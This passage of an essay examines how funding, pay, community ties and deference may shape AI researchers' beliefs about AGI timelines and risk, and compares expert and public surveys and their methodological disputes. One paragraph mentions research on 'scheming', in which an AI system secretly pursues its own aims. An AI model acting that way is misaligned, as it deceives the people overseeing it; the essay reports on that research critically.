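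The laboratories depend on investors. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes as the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up to that point. Investors pay such sums for the prospect of something like AGI rather than a slightly better chatbot. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depends on managing investors' expectations and showing growing revenue. This gives the laboratories a clear motive to promise a great deal. The effect on individual engineers is less direct and probably works through leaders, who decide which projects get computing power and set the tone of the internal conversations that staff described.

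AI safety organisations rely heavily on a few donors who already think the danger is serious. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on the community's insularity. A grantee who spends a year studying the risk and concludes that it is tiny may have done valuable work, but will find it hard to make a case for a second year of funding.

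Ahmed and her co-authors identify four practices that hold the safety community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These practices reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the community through a forum, start from its forecasts, get career advice based on them, and then do research that other members read and judge. The co-authors argue that this culture combines moral convictions with claims about knowledge. They also note that its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. If a company researcher, a professor and a policy adviser all give similar timelines, their views may therefore appear independent but come from the same forum.

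This is a good description of how opinions could spread, but it does not measure how much anyone's opinion changed. Much of it would also fit any young field. Roboticists have their own conferences, competitions and favourite forecasts, and that is no reason to think robots don't work. The description is most useful as a warning against judging a view by how many people in the community hold it.

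### Ridicule and silence

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger also co-wrote the interview study, so his account and the doctoral student's fear of looking like a crackpot are not entirely independent evidence.

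Ridicule also affects people who aren't its targets. Suppose Maria and four of her colleagues each think AGI is likely within ten years but say nothing at work for fear of ridicule. Each of the five thinks that nobody else in the department agrees. A visitor who asked around would get the same impression, as would next year's students.

Researchers do misjudge one another in this way. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, from May to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, then predicted what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing from five bands of 20 percentage points each.

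Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on the claim that scaling up existing techniques with the computing power and data that might become available this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. A researcher who doubted the claim could therefore have felt outnumbered while belonging to a majority of nearly five to one. Respondents also underestimated by 19 percentage points the share of their colleagues who thought most NLP research was of dubious scientific value. Michael and colleagues suggest that people with such criticisms may be less likely to voice them in public, or that others take the vocal critics to be unrepresentative. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, although the differences between confidence groups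 were mostly too small to be meaningful.

Respondents were, however, roughly right about their colleagues' views on AGI. Some 58% thought that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% thought that recent work was a significant step towards AGI. That respondents predicted this split counts against the idea that ridicule was hiding a large body of believers in 2022, though a student might still have hesitated to raise the subject with an adviser.

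Only 327 of about 6,300 eligible researchers answered the survey, and 37% of respondents had heard of it through Twitter, so true support for scaling may have differed from 17%. But the average prediction of that support would have been right only if researchers who did not answer were nearly three times as likely to support scaling as those who did.

Formal company review can also keep researchers quiet. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The employee said that researchers could make claims about AI's benefits far more easily than claims about its drawbacks, and that some avoided projects they did not expect to get through review. Such a process would make the published record too optimistic even if every author were honest. This is one person's anonymous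 account of one company, but outsiders cannot see which papers researchers chose not to write.

People in the safety community discuss their work mostly with each other. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Many post their work on LessWrong, an online forum with roots in Yudkowsky's writing. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Discussion on these forums is quick and often rigorous, but a critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken is unlikely to spend months earning admission to the Alignment Forum.

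### Borrowed opinions

Nobody can check every argument about AGI, so people adopt the views of others who seem better informed. This is sensible until many of them defer to the same few people and then treat one another's agreement as confirmation.

Garfinkel thought this had happened among effective altruists who worried about AI. Writing in about 2020, he remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that the risk was very high and that AGI would probably come soon and suddenly. The mood had since softened, and he did not think new evidence could fully explain the change. Many of the arguments that had persuaded people to expect more gradual progress could have appeared ten years earlier, and some had. He concluded that something had gone wrong, either when people became alarmed or when they later relaxed, and that there had been "too much epistemic deference within the community". People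 had also often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic its prominent members were, which is the same kind of error that the NLP survey found.

Another commenter recalled, as an example, that people around them had worried for a time that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although nobody could say who these people were or how short their timelines were. Some of the worried people analysed brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. The commenter thought they would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

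The same commenter disputed Garfinkel's history, saying that hardly anyone had changed their mind since 2017 and that the average had moved because younger people with different views had joined. Two well-placed insiders disagreed about whether persuasion or selection had changed their own community over three years, so memory can do little to settle the question. Garfinkel's account also doesn't show that the people who deferred were wrong. The community moved towards longer timelines shortly before language models began to improve very quickly, so the later view may have been more mistaken than the earlier one.

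### Pay, shares and uncomfortable conclusions

The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Shares in a laboratory are also worth more if investors expect rapid progress, so an engineer who holds them has a motive to believe that AGI is near, which would also make the work historic. The engineer also has a motive to believe that AGI will be safe, because otherwise the work may be helping to cause a disaster.

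People who come to think that their work is harmful can leave, move to a different project, or decide that the harm is less likely than they feared. Changing the estimate is the easiest of these, and some people give this as a reason not to join a laboratory at all. Researchers can also relieve their discomfort by accepting that the risk is high and concluding that careful people had better build AGI before careless ones do. Company leaders make this argument in public, and Transformer calls it "safety-washing". Laboratory researchers can therefore hold a high risk estimate without discomfort, as long as they believe their employer is one of the careful ones. If so, salary and shares may distort people's views about what should be done more than they distort their stated probabilities.

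University researchers have less money at stake in AGI, but it could make their skills less valuable. A professor who has spent twenty years learning to do research well has a motive to doubt that a machine will soon do it better. One professor interviewed by Field and colleagues said that if AI could improve itself, companies would no longer need so many researchers, who would "become irrelevant". Concern about lost jobs or relevance, which makes long timelines more comfortable to believe in, came up in six of the 25 interviews.

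Safety researchers may find it comfortable to believe that AI threatens everyone alive, because that would make their work enormously important. If the threat is small, they may have given up better-paid careers for very little. The forum writer Violet Hour observes that even pessimistic beliefs can be "convenient" in this way, because good news about AI might mean that one's own projects and community have achieved less than one thought. A commenter on *casebash's Shortform*, discussing a start-up that some people feared would speed up AI, worried instead about optimists who can easily find work that depends on their not changing their minds. The commenter wrote that the difference in rewards is "epistemically toxic" even if such people are honest.

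This kind of motive can affect research as well as opinions. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, is repeating the errors of ape-language research half a century ago. Those scientists wanted to find language in apes and read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that AGI might be close, and a model's output can often be read in more than one way. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk seriously.

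### The certainty trough

Sociologists of science studied the relation between closeness to a technology and confidence in it long before language models existed. In 1990 Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, published *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant outsiders fear it, and he proposed a different pattern.

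In the missile case, the people who produced the accuracy figures knew what assumptions had gone into them and were fairly uncertain. People who were committed to the missile programme and relied on the figures without producing them were much less uncertain. People who were alienated from the programme or committed to a rival technology were the most uncertain. One of them was Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bomber aircraft and made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips for the committed users (the certainty trough) and then rises steeply.

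MacKenzie was building on an idea that Harry Collins called "distance lends enchantment". Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent decades observing physicists search for gravitational waves. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) give two reasons why scientists just outside a dispute become certain sooner than the specialists in it. The specialists constantly hear their rivals' counter-arguments, while other scientists learn about the dispute from conversations, journals and news reports that leave out most of the detail. People who use the results also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, and have no use for small doubts. Once they have decided, the doubts become harder for anyone to sustain.

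In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins added that scientific work looks more decisively perfect "or wrong" from further away. His idea therefore predicts both confident believers and confident dismissers among people far from AI research, and more hesitation among those who do it. University College London researchers have since invoked the phrase in a survey of AI researchers. MacKenzie's version more specifically predicts great confidence among investors, executives and programmers who build products on language models, and great doubt among researchers whose own methods have lost money and students to those models.

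Both ideas are about confidence, so they do not directly predict earlier or later timelines. An engineer who trains models might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2065. An investor who relies on that engineer's company might give 2031, 2034 and 2038 for the same probabilities. Both medians are 2034, so a survey that published only medians would show no difference between them. Testing the certainty trough would require comparing the spread of each person's forecast.

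The interviews by Field and colleagues fit this theory poorly. Laboratory researchers should be less sure than others because they make the models, yet they mostly saw a clear path to automated research. The theory could still hold if most laboratory staff count as committed users, since each engineer produces only a small part of a model and relies on colleagues for the rest. That is plausible, but the theory would then fit whatever laboratory staff believed.

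Myanna Lahsen met the same difficulty when she studied the builders of global climate models. She found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, because many groups in different places contribute to each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. If that holds for AI, the doubts of a scientist who tests language models may deserve more attention than the confidence of the people who trained them. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, raises the further problem that people at different distances from the production of knowledge also differ in other ways. Goldwater was further from missile testing than an engineer was, but he was also running for president. A professor may likewise doubt that language models will lead to AGI because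 they are far from the work, because they favour a rival research programme, or because the models have real faults.

People can be uncertain about a model without distrusting it. In *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor that the more people know about models, the less they trust them, yet she and thousands of her colleagues still rely on them. An AI researcher can likewise know a model's faults in detail and still expect AGI soon.

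### When a motive should lower trust

The main reply to these arguments is that a motive for holding a belief does not make the belief false. Rejecting a claim only because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A drug may work even though the company testing it wants the trial to succeed. Likewise, AGI may be close even if everyone who says so owns shares in AI companies, and it may be dangerous even if everyone who says so depends on the same donor.

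The motives also conflict too much to support one conclusion. Laboratory staff have reasons to expect AGI soon and to think it safe, professors have reasons to expect it late, and safety researchers have reasons to think it dangerous. But safety researchers also have families and would presumably like to be wrong, as Bengio has said he would. A critic can therefore find a motive to explain away any answer. If laboratory staff call the risk low, the critic can say they are protecting their business, and if they call it high, that they are advertising how powerful their product is. Because commercial interest can explain both answers, it doesn't predict which one they will give.

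A speaker's motives matter less when others can check the argument than when they have to take it on trust. The calculation by Chan and colleagues of whether AI research could speed itself up is right or wrong regardless of who employs them, and readers can replace its numbers with their own. But when someone says that anyone who had seen the unreleased models would agree, listeners have to consider how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were false.

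Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance and then hears a researcher predict it. A disinterested researcher might make this prediction 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Because the prediction is three times as likely if true, it raises the reader's estimate to 50%. Now suppose the researcher's job rewards the prediction, so that the figures are 98% and 75%. The same prediction then raises the estimate only to about 30%. The researcher's bias is a reason to learn less from the prediction, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Testimony against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence, so if the researcher with the motive instead says that AGI will not come by 2030, the estimate falls to under 3%, compared with about 5% after the same statement from the disinterested researcher.

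If selection, colleagues and incentives shape belief, readers should give much less weight to an employee's optimistic account of unpublished results, especially if the company would have blocked a pessimistic one. They should also give less weight to a safety researcher's interpretation of ambiguous model behaviour until someone with no stake in the answer has examined the same transcripts. Both accounts deserve more weight as outsiders gain access to the evidence. So do claims from people who sacrifice or risk something significant by making them, such as a laboratory researcher who gives up shares to speak freely or a student who risks an adviser's good opinion.

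There is more reason to trust university sceptics when they point to a specific failure that anyone can reproduce than when they say that nobody serious in the field believes in AGI. A professor who says the latter may be relying on colleagues who have learned to keep quiet. In 2022, NLP researchers misjudged their own field's view of scaling by 30 percentage points. Asking researchers directly is a much better way to find out what they think than relying on a colleague's impression.

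## What surveys show about the differences between groups

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on AGI and its dangers, and describes the newest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), reports on a still larger sample. It also summarises two surveys that compared experts with the public, one by the Pew Research Center (2025) and one by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025). Leaders of the AI safety community answered a short questionnaire before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of the American public.

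| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Somewhat above 15% | Year of even odds for HLMI; chance that it turns out extremely badly | 2061; median 5% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, late 2019 | 524 authors from two conferences | 20% | Year of even odds for machines doing all or almost all human tasks; chance of an extremely bad outcome | 2060; median 2% |
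| AI Impacts, summer 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060; median 5% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047; median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4.3% | Greatest single worry about AI; balance of benefits and risks | 3.4% named existential risk; 87% thought benefits outweigh or balance risks |
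| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | 10% | Year of even odds for HLMI; chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 2042; median 10% |
| Bao and co-authors, published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists, and a public sample | 8% of scientists | How large AI's risks and benefits are | 40.9% of scientists and 21.2% of the public saw both as high |
| Pew, published 2025 | 1,013 AI experts, and the US public | – | AI's effects on society; regulation | Experts more optimistic; both groups want more regulation |
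| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | – | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| Existential Security summit, February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | – | Year of even odds for AGI; chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 2033; median 25% |

The questions differ too much between surveys to rank the groups by the last column. The AI Impacts rounds are the easiest to compare with one another because their wording has hardly changed.

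### The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find an address for at its chosen venues. It used the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML until 2022 and added four more venues in 2023. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Each respondent receives about $50 and sees a random selection of the questions.

Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024. The additional venues do not explain the 13-year change, because Grace and colleagues report that the 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. The date for full automation of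 labour first moved later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, and then earlier, to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

These shifts are large compared with many of the differences between groups. People with similar training and jobs changed their collective answer by 13 years in just over a year. So if two groups were surveyed in different years, part of any gap between them reflects what happened in AI in the meantime.

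The risk estimates moved much less. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a median chance of 20% for an extremely good outcome in 2016, but by 2022 the median had fallen to 10%. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

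The median answer to the question about extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This doubling is mostly an effect of round numbers. People usually answer such questions with figures like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one figure to the next when only a few people change their minds. Across the three wordings of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023. Portfolio puts the share in 2024 at 51%, just enough to raise the median to 10%. The mean answer to the broadest wording rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

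Even the newest round reflects researchers' views in December 2024. The answers Playtech reports from the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers add up to 66% who thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. But the poll was small, and its definition of AGI set a much lower bar than HLMI, so it is only weak evidence that researchers' timelines have continued to shorten.

### Safety leaders and other worried groups

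The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In February 2026 the organisers asked people due to attend for their estimates, and 59 agreed to let them publish the answers. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. For risk, the median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

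The leaders' date of 2033 is nine years earlier than the other researchers' date for HLMI (2042) and 65 years earlier than their date for full automation of labour (2098). The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. Because this definition is about jobs, it is closer to full automation of labour than to HLMI.

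The gap could also be much smaller than nine years, because the researchers answered 14 months before the leaders did. In the 14 months before that, the researchers' HLMI date had come forward by five years. Another shift of the same size would have brought it to 2037, four years after the leaders' date.

The leaders gave clearly higher estimates of risk than the researchers. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 about the next 100 years, a similar deadline to 2100, their median answer was 5%, a fifth of the leaders' figure. Some leaders read the question in unusual ways, though these readings did not all shift their answers in the same direction. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another refused to count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

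The guest list accounts for at least part of the difference. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to make a career of preventing one, and people who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings. One critic complained that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, then gave them essays by leading proponents of those ideas. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people who care about it, but doubted that the essays had much influence, since many guests had probably answered before reading them. Either way, the 59 answers come from one circle, so they are poor evidence of what an ordinary researcher would come to think after a few years of working on safety.

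People interested in AI risk can give high estimates without being leaders in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the broad AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, well above the safety leaders' 34%. The comparison is rough because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the 2023 researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a forecasting survey whose participants it describes as mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Only 38% of AI Impacts' respondents had given 10% or more in 2023.

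The Harvard audience's estimates were at least as high as the safety leaders', which we would not expect if closeness to the research produced high estimates. Interest in the subject seems to predict high estimates better than closeness to the research does.

The 2022 exercise that compared AI experts with superforecasters put one question to several kinds of specialist. Experts on nuclear and biological risks, who had no special reason to know about AI, gave a median of 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. A group of 15 general specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was the outlier. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The medians are therefore imprecise, and the real difference could be far smaller or larger than the eightfold gap between them.

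### What researchers say they worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers questions from British public opinion surveys and added an open one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They wanted to avoid predictions because they think that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as oracles and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers whose papers had appeared in an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Their sample was broader than that of AI Impacts because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and respondents were not paid. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues report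 a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in their analysis are 4.3% of those invited.

Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks greater. But they considered it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey.

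The team sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

The 3% figure depends on how the team categorized the answers. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0%). It put an answer that AGI was approaching before people were ready for it under safety. The AI Impacts question, by contrast, explicitly includes permanent disempowerment. Adding these four categories to the 3% gives 12% at most, or less if some answers appear in two categories. Most of the researchers would still have named something else, but "about one in ten" is as defensible a reading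 of these answers as "3%".

Industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They more often named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. About 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics wanted companies to train AI only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, which was not a significant difference. The two groups also gave similar answers about whether most people understand AI's risks and whether computer scientists understand them best.

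With about 50 categories of worry to compare, two or three differences would pass the usual statistical test by chance. The results on hype and the environment are far too strong to be explained that way. O'Donovan and colleagues report no test result for jobs, where the gap of two percentage points could be chance. They also report no difference between the sectors on existential risk. Their survey did not ask for dates or probabilities, so it cannot show whether company staff expect AGI sooner.

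### Why "3%" and "38% to 51%" can both be true

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. The share was 38% for an extremely bad outcome assuming HLMI will exist, 41% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, 47% for the same question without a deadline, and 51% for the question about human inability to control AI. All of these figures seem hard to reconcile with UCL's 3%.

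But UCL asked which danger worries a person most, while AI Impacts asked how probable one particular danger is. Maria, the invented doctoral student, may think AI has a 10% chance of eventually ending in catastrophe and be almost certain that it is filling social media with false stories today. If the false stories worry her more, she belongs to AI Impacts' 47% but not to UCL's 3%. Both results could be accurate in a department of 100 researchers if 47 gave a probability of at least 10% and 44 of those worried more about something else.

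In 2023, AI Impacts asked its survey respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned.

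Both surveys also found that most researchers are hopeful. In AI Impacts' 2023 sample, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

It is unclear how literally researchers mean their probabilities. A real 10% chance of extinction would be far worse than any amount of false news, so one might expect people who believed in it to mention it. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. The danger may also seem too distant, or too far outside researchers' control, to be their main worry. Katja Grace partly agrees with the critics on this point, saying in AI Impacts' FAQ that it isn't clear what researchers have in mind when they answer the extinction questions, and that in her experience they often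 express more concern about other issues. She thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they give.

### Whether the closest researchers are less certain

O'Donovan and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Such a finding would have been welcome evidence for the certainty trough, which has had little testing on AI.

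The survey found a great variety of worries but did not measure how certain respondents were about them. The variety does not show that individual respondents had doubts, since people with different worries can each be completely sure of their own.

One result is indirect evidence against the claim. When asked how companies should be allowed to use training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. But many members of the public may never have considered the question, and Collins and MacKenzie meant a different kind of uncertainty. The public is also the wrong comparison, because the certainty trough concerns committed users such as managers or investors, whom UCL did not survey as a group.

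UCL could have made a rough comparison within its own sample. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 20% said somewhat and about 5% said slightly. If the theory holds, those whose jobs mostly involve AI might choose the middle of the scale more often on a question such as whether AGI is inevitable. Overall, 51% agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed, but the published results do not break these answers down by how closely people work with AI.

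The AI Impacts surveys suit the test better, even though O'Donovan and colleagues criticise them for masking uncertainty. The spread of each respondent's forecast shows how unsure that person is. Respondents also report which area of AI they have worked in longest, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so an analyst could check whether people who work on large models give wider ranges than people in neighbouring fields.

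### Experts and the public

Researchers and the public differ most clearly on AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. 28% of the public believed that the risks outweigh the benefits, about three times the share among researchers. The two groups were much closer on harms. Both had disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three concerns. The fourth was worse customer service for the public and reduced social contact for researchers.

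These comparisons set a British public against researchers in 92 countries, but UCL found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest.

Bao and co-authors used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers:

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
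| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits, and this was the most common view among them. This fits poorly with the idea that experts see nothing to fear, or that they are more frightened than everyone else. Pew's survey of 1,013 experts fits the same pattern, since the experts were more optimistic than the American public but shared its wish for more regulation.

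None of this shows whether working with AI makes people optimistic or attracts people who already were.

The surveys do not show whether researchers or the public are more afraid of human extinction from AI. SmarterArticles reports that 53% of the Americans YouGov polled in October 2025 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Researchers gave percentages instead, and nobody knows whether a researcher who answers 10% would have chosen "somewhat likely" or "not very likely" in YouGov's poll. Fear does not keep Americans away from the technology, since 85% of the chatbot users in the poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

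In a 2023 poll of 2,068 American voters, the third who had tried AI were less concerned in general than those who had not. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had far more experience than either group, yet Grace and colleagues found them about as concerned as the voters who had never tried AI. This suggests that concern does not simply fall as people become more familiar with AI. The poll also does not show that using AI reassured anyone, because people who try a new product early may have been less worried to begin with.

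In 2023, 55% of the researchers AI Impacts asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

The public also expects slower progress than experts do. Asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the public gave a median answer of 2037, experts 2030, and superforecasters 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

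### The dispute over wording and non-response

AI Impacts' critics object to its questions, its funders and its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints soon after the 2023 results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He thought it invited "baseless speculation" because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction, and that such speculation distracts from urgent problems.

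Grace replied that it matters whether most researchers consider the risk real, and that at least one survey should ask them. She adds in her FAQ that many people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried, so even rough guesses are informative if they show that this is wrong. That is a fair reason to ask, but it does not make the answers reliable. Dietterich doubted that most respondents analyse the risk carefully. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives his doubt some support, as it found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

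Wording can have a huge effect on estimates of small probabilities. In one experiment, some college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before estimating existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates asked the other way. If AI researchers responded similarly, their 5% median would mean very little. Grace thinks this is unlikely, because someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. She also points out that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. AI Impacts could do so by showing the same examples to a random part of its next sample.

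Critics also object that AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, some of which have supported campaigns on existential risk. Grace calls this a reasonable concern in general, but says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little need to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

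Surveys by other teams provide a check on AI Impacts' results. In the 2019 survey, authors from the same two conferences answered the same outcome question, and their median for an extremely bad result was 2%, less than half AI Impacts' figure of 5%. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Both results confirm that a substantial minority of researchers take the danger seriously, but they give less support to 5% as the field's typical estimate.

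The most difficult objection concerns the 85% of researchers who did not answer in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally does not reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email, or people keen to share their opinions. She also criticises AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

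Grace's strongest evidence against this comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so a high turnout of AI safety enthusiasts cannot explain the headline figure. Only about 10% of the sample called the subject a particular interest. Few people quit at the alarming questions, either, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Even if everyone who quit had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

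This rules out one kind of bias but not the kind that Dietterich represents, in which unconcerned people see what the survey is about and stay away. When AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part in 2024, only 12 did, and two of them included objections of this sort among their reasons. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the share among non-respondents were ten points lower, at 48%, the median for everyone would fall below 5%. The finding that many researchers see a serious risk depends much less on what non-respondents think, because nearly 1,600 respondents gave a chance of 5% or more.

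UCL's survey is more exposed to the same problem because it had a lower response rate, offered no payment and does not appear to have compared respondents with people who didn't respond. Grace also notes that about a fifth of the completed surveys were left out of the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical.

A direct test would be to pay a random group of invited researchers much more than $50, so that far more of them reply, and compare their answers with those of the usual respondents. Grace lists this among the improvements AI Impacts could still make.

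## What reading and doctoral study do to researchers' views

There are two largely separate literatures on AI, and someone can read widely in one without encountering the other. Machine-learning papers propose a way of building or training a model, compare it with earlier models on standard tests, and rarely mention AGI. Writing on AI safety covers how systems far more capable than today's might behave and whether people could control them.

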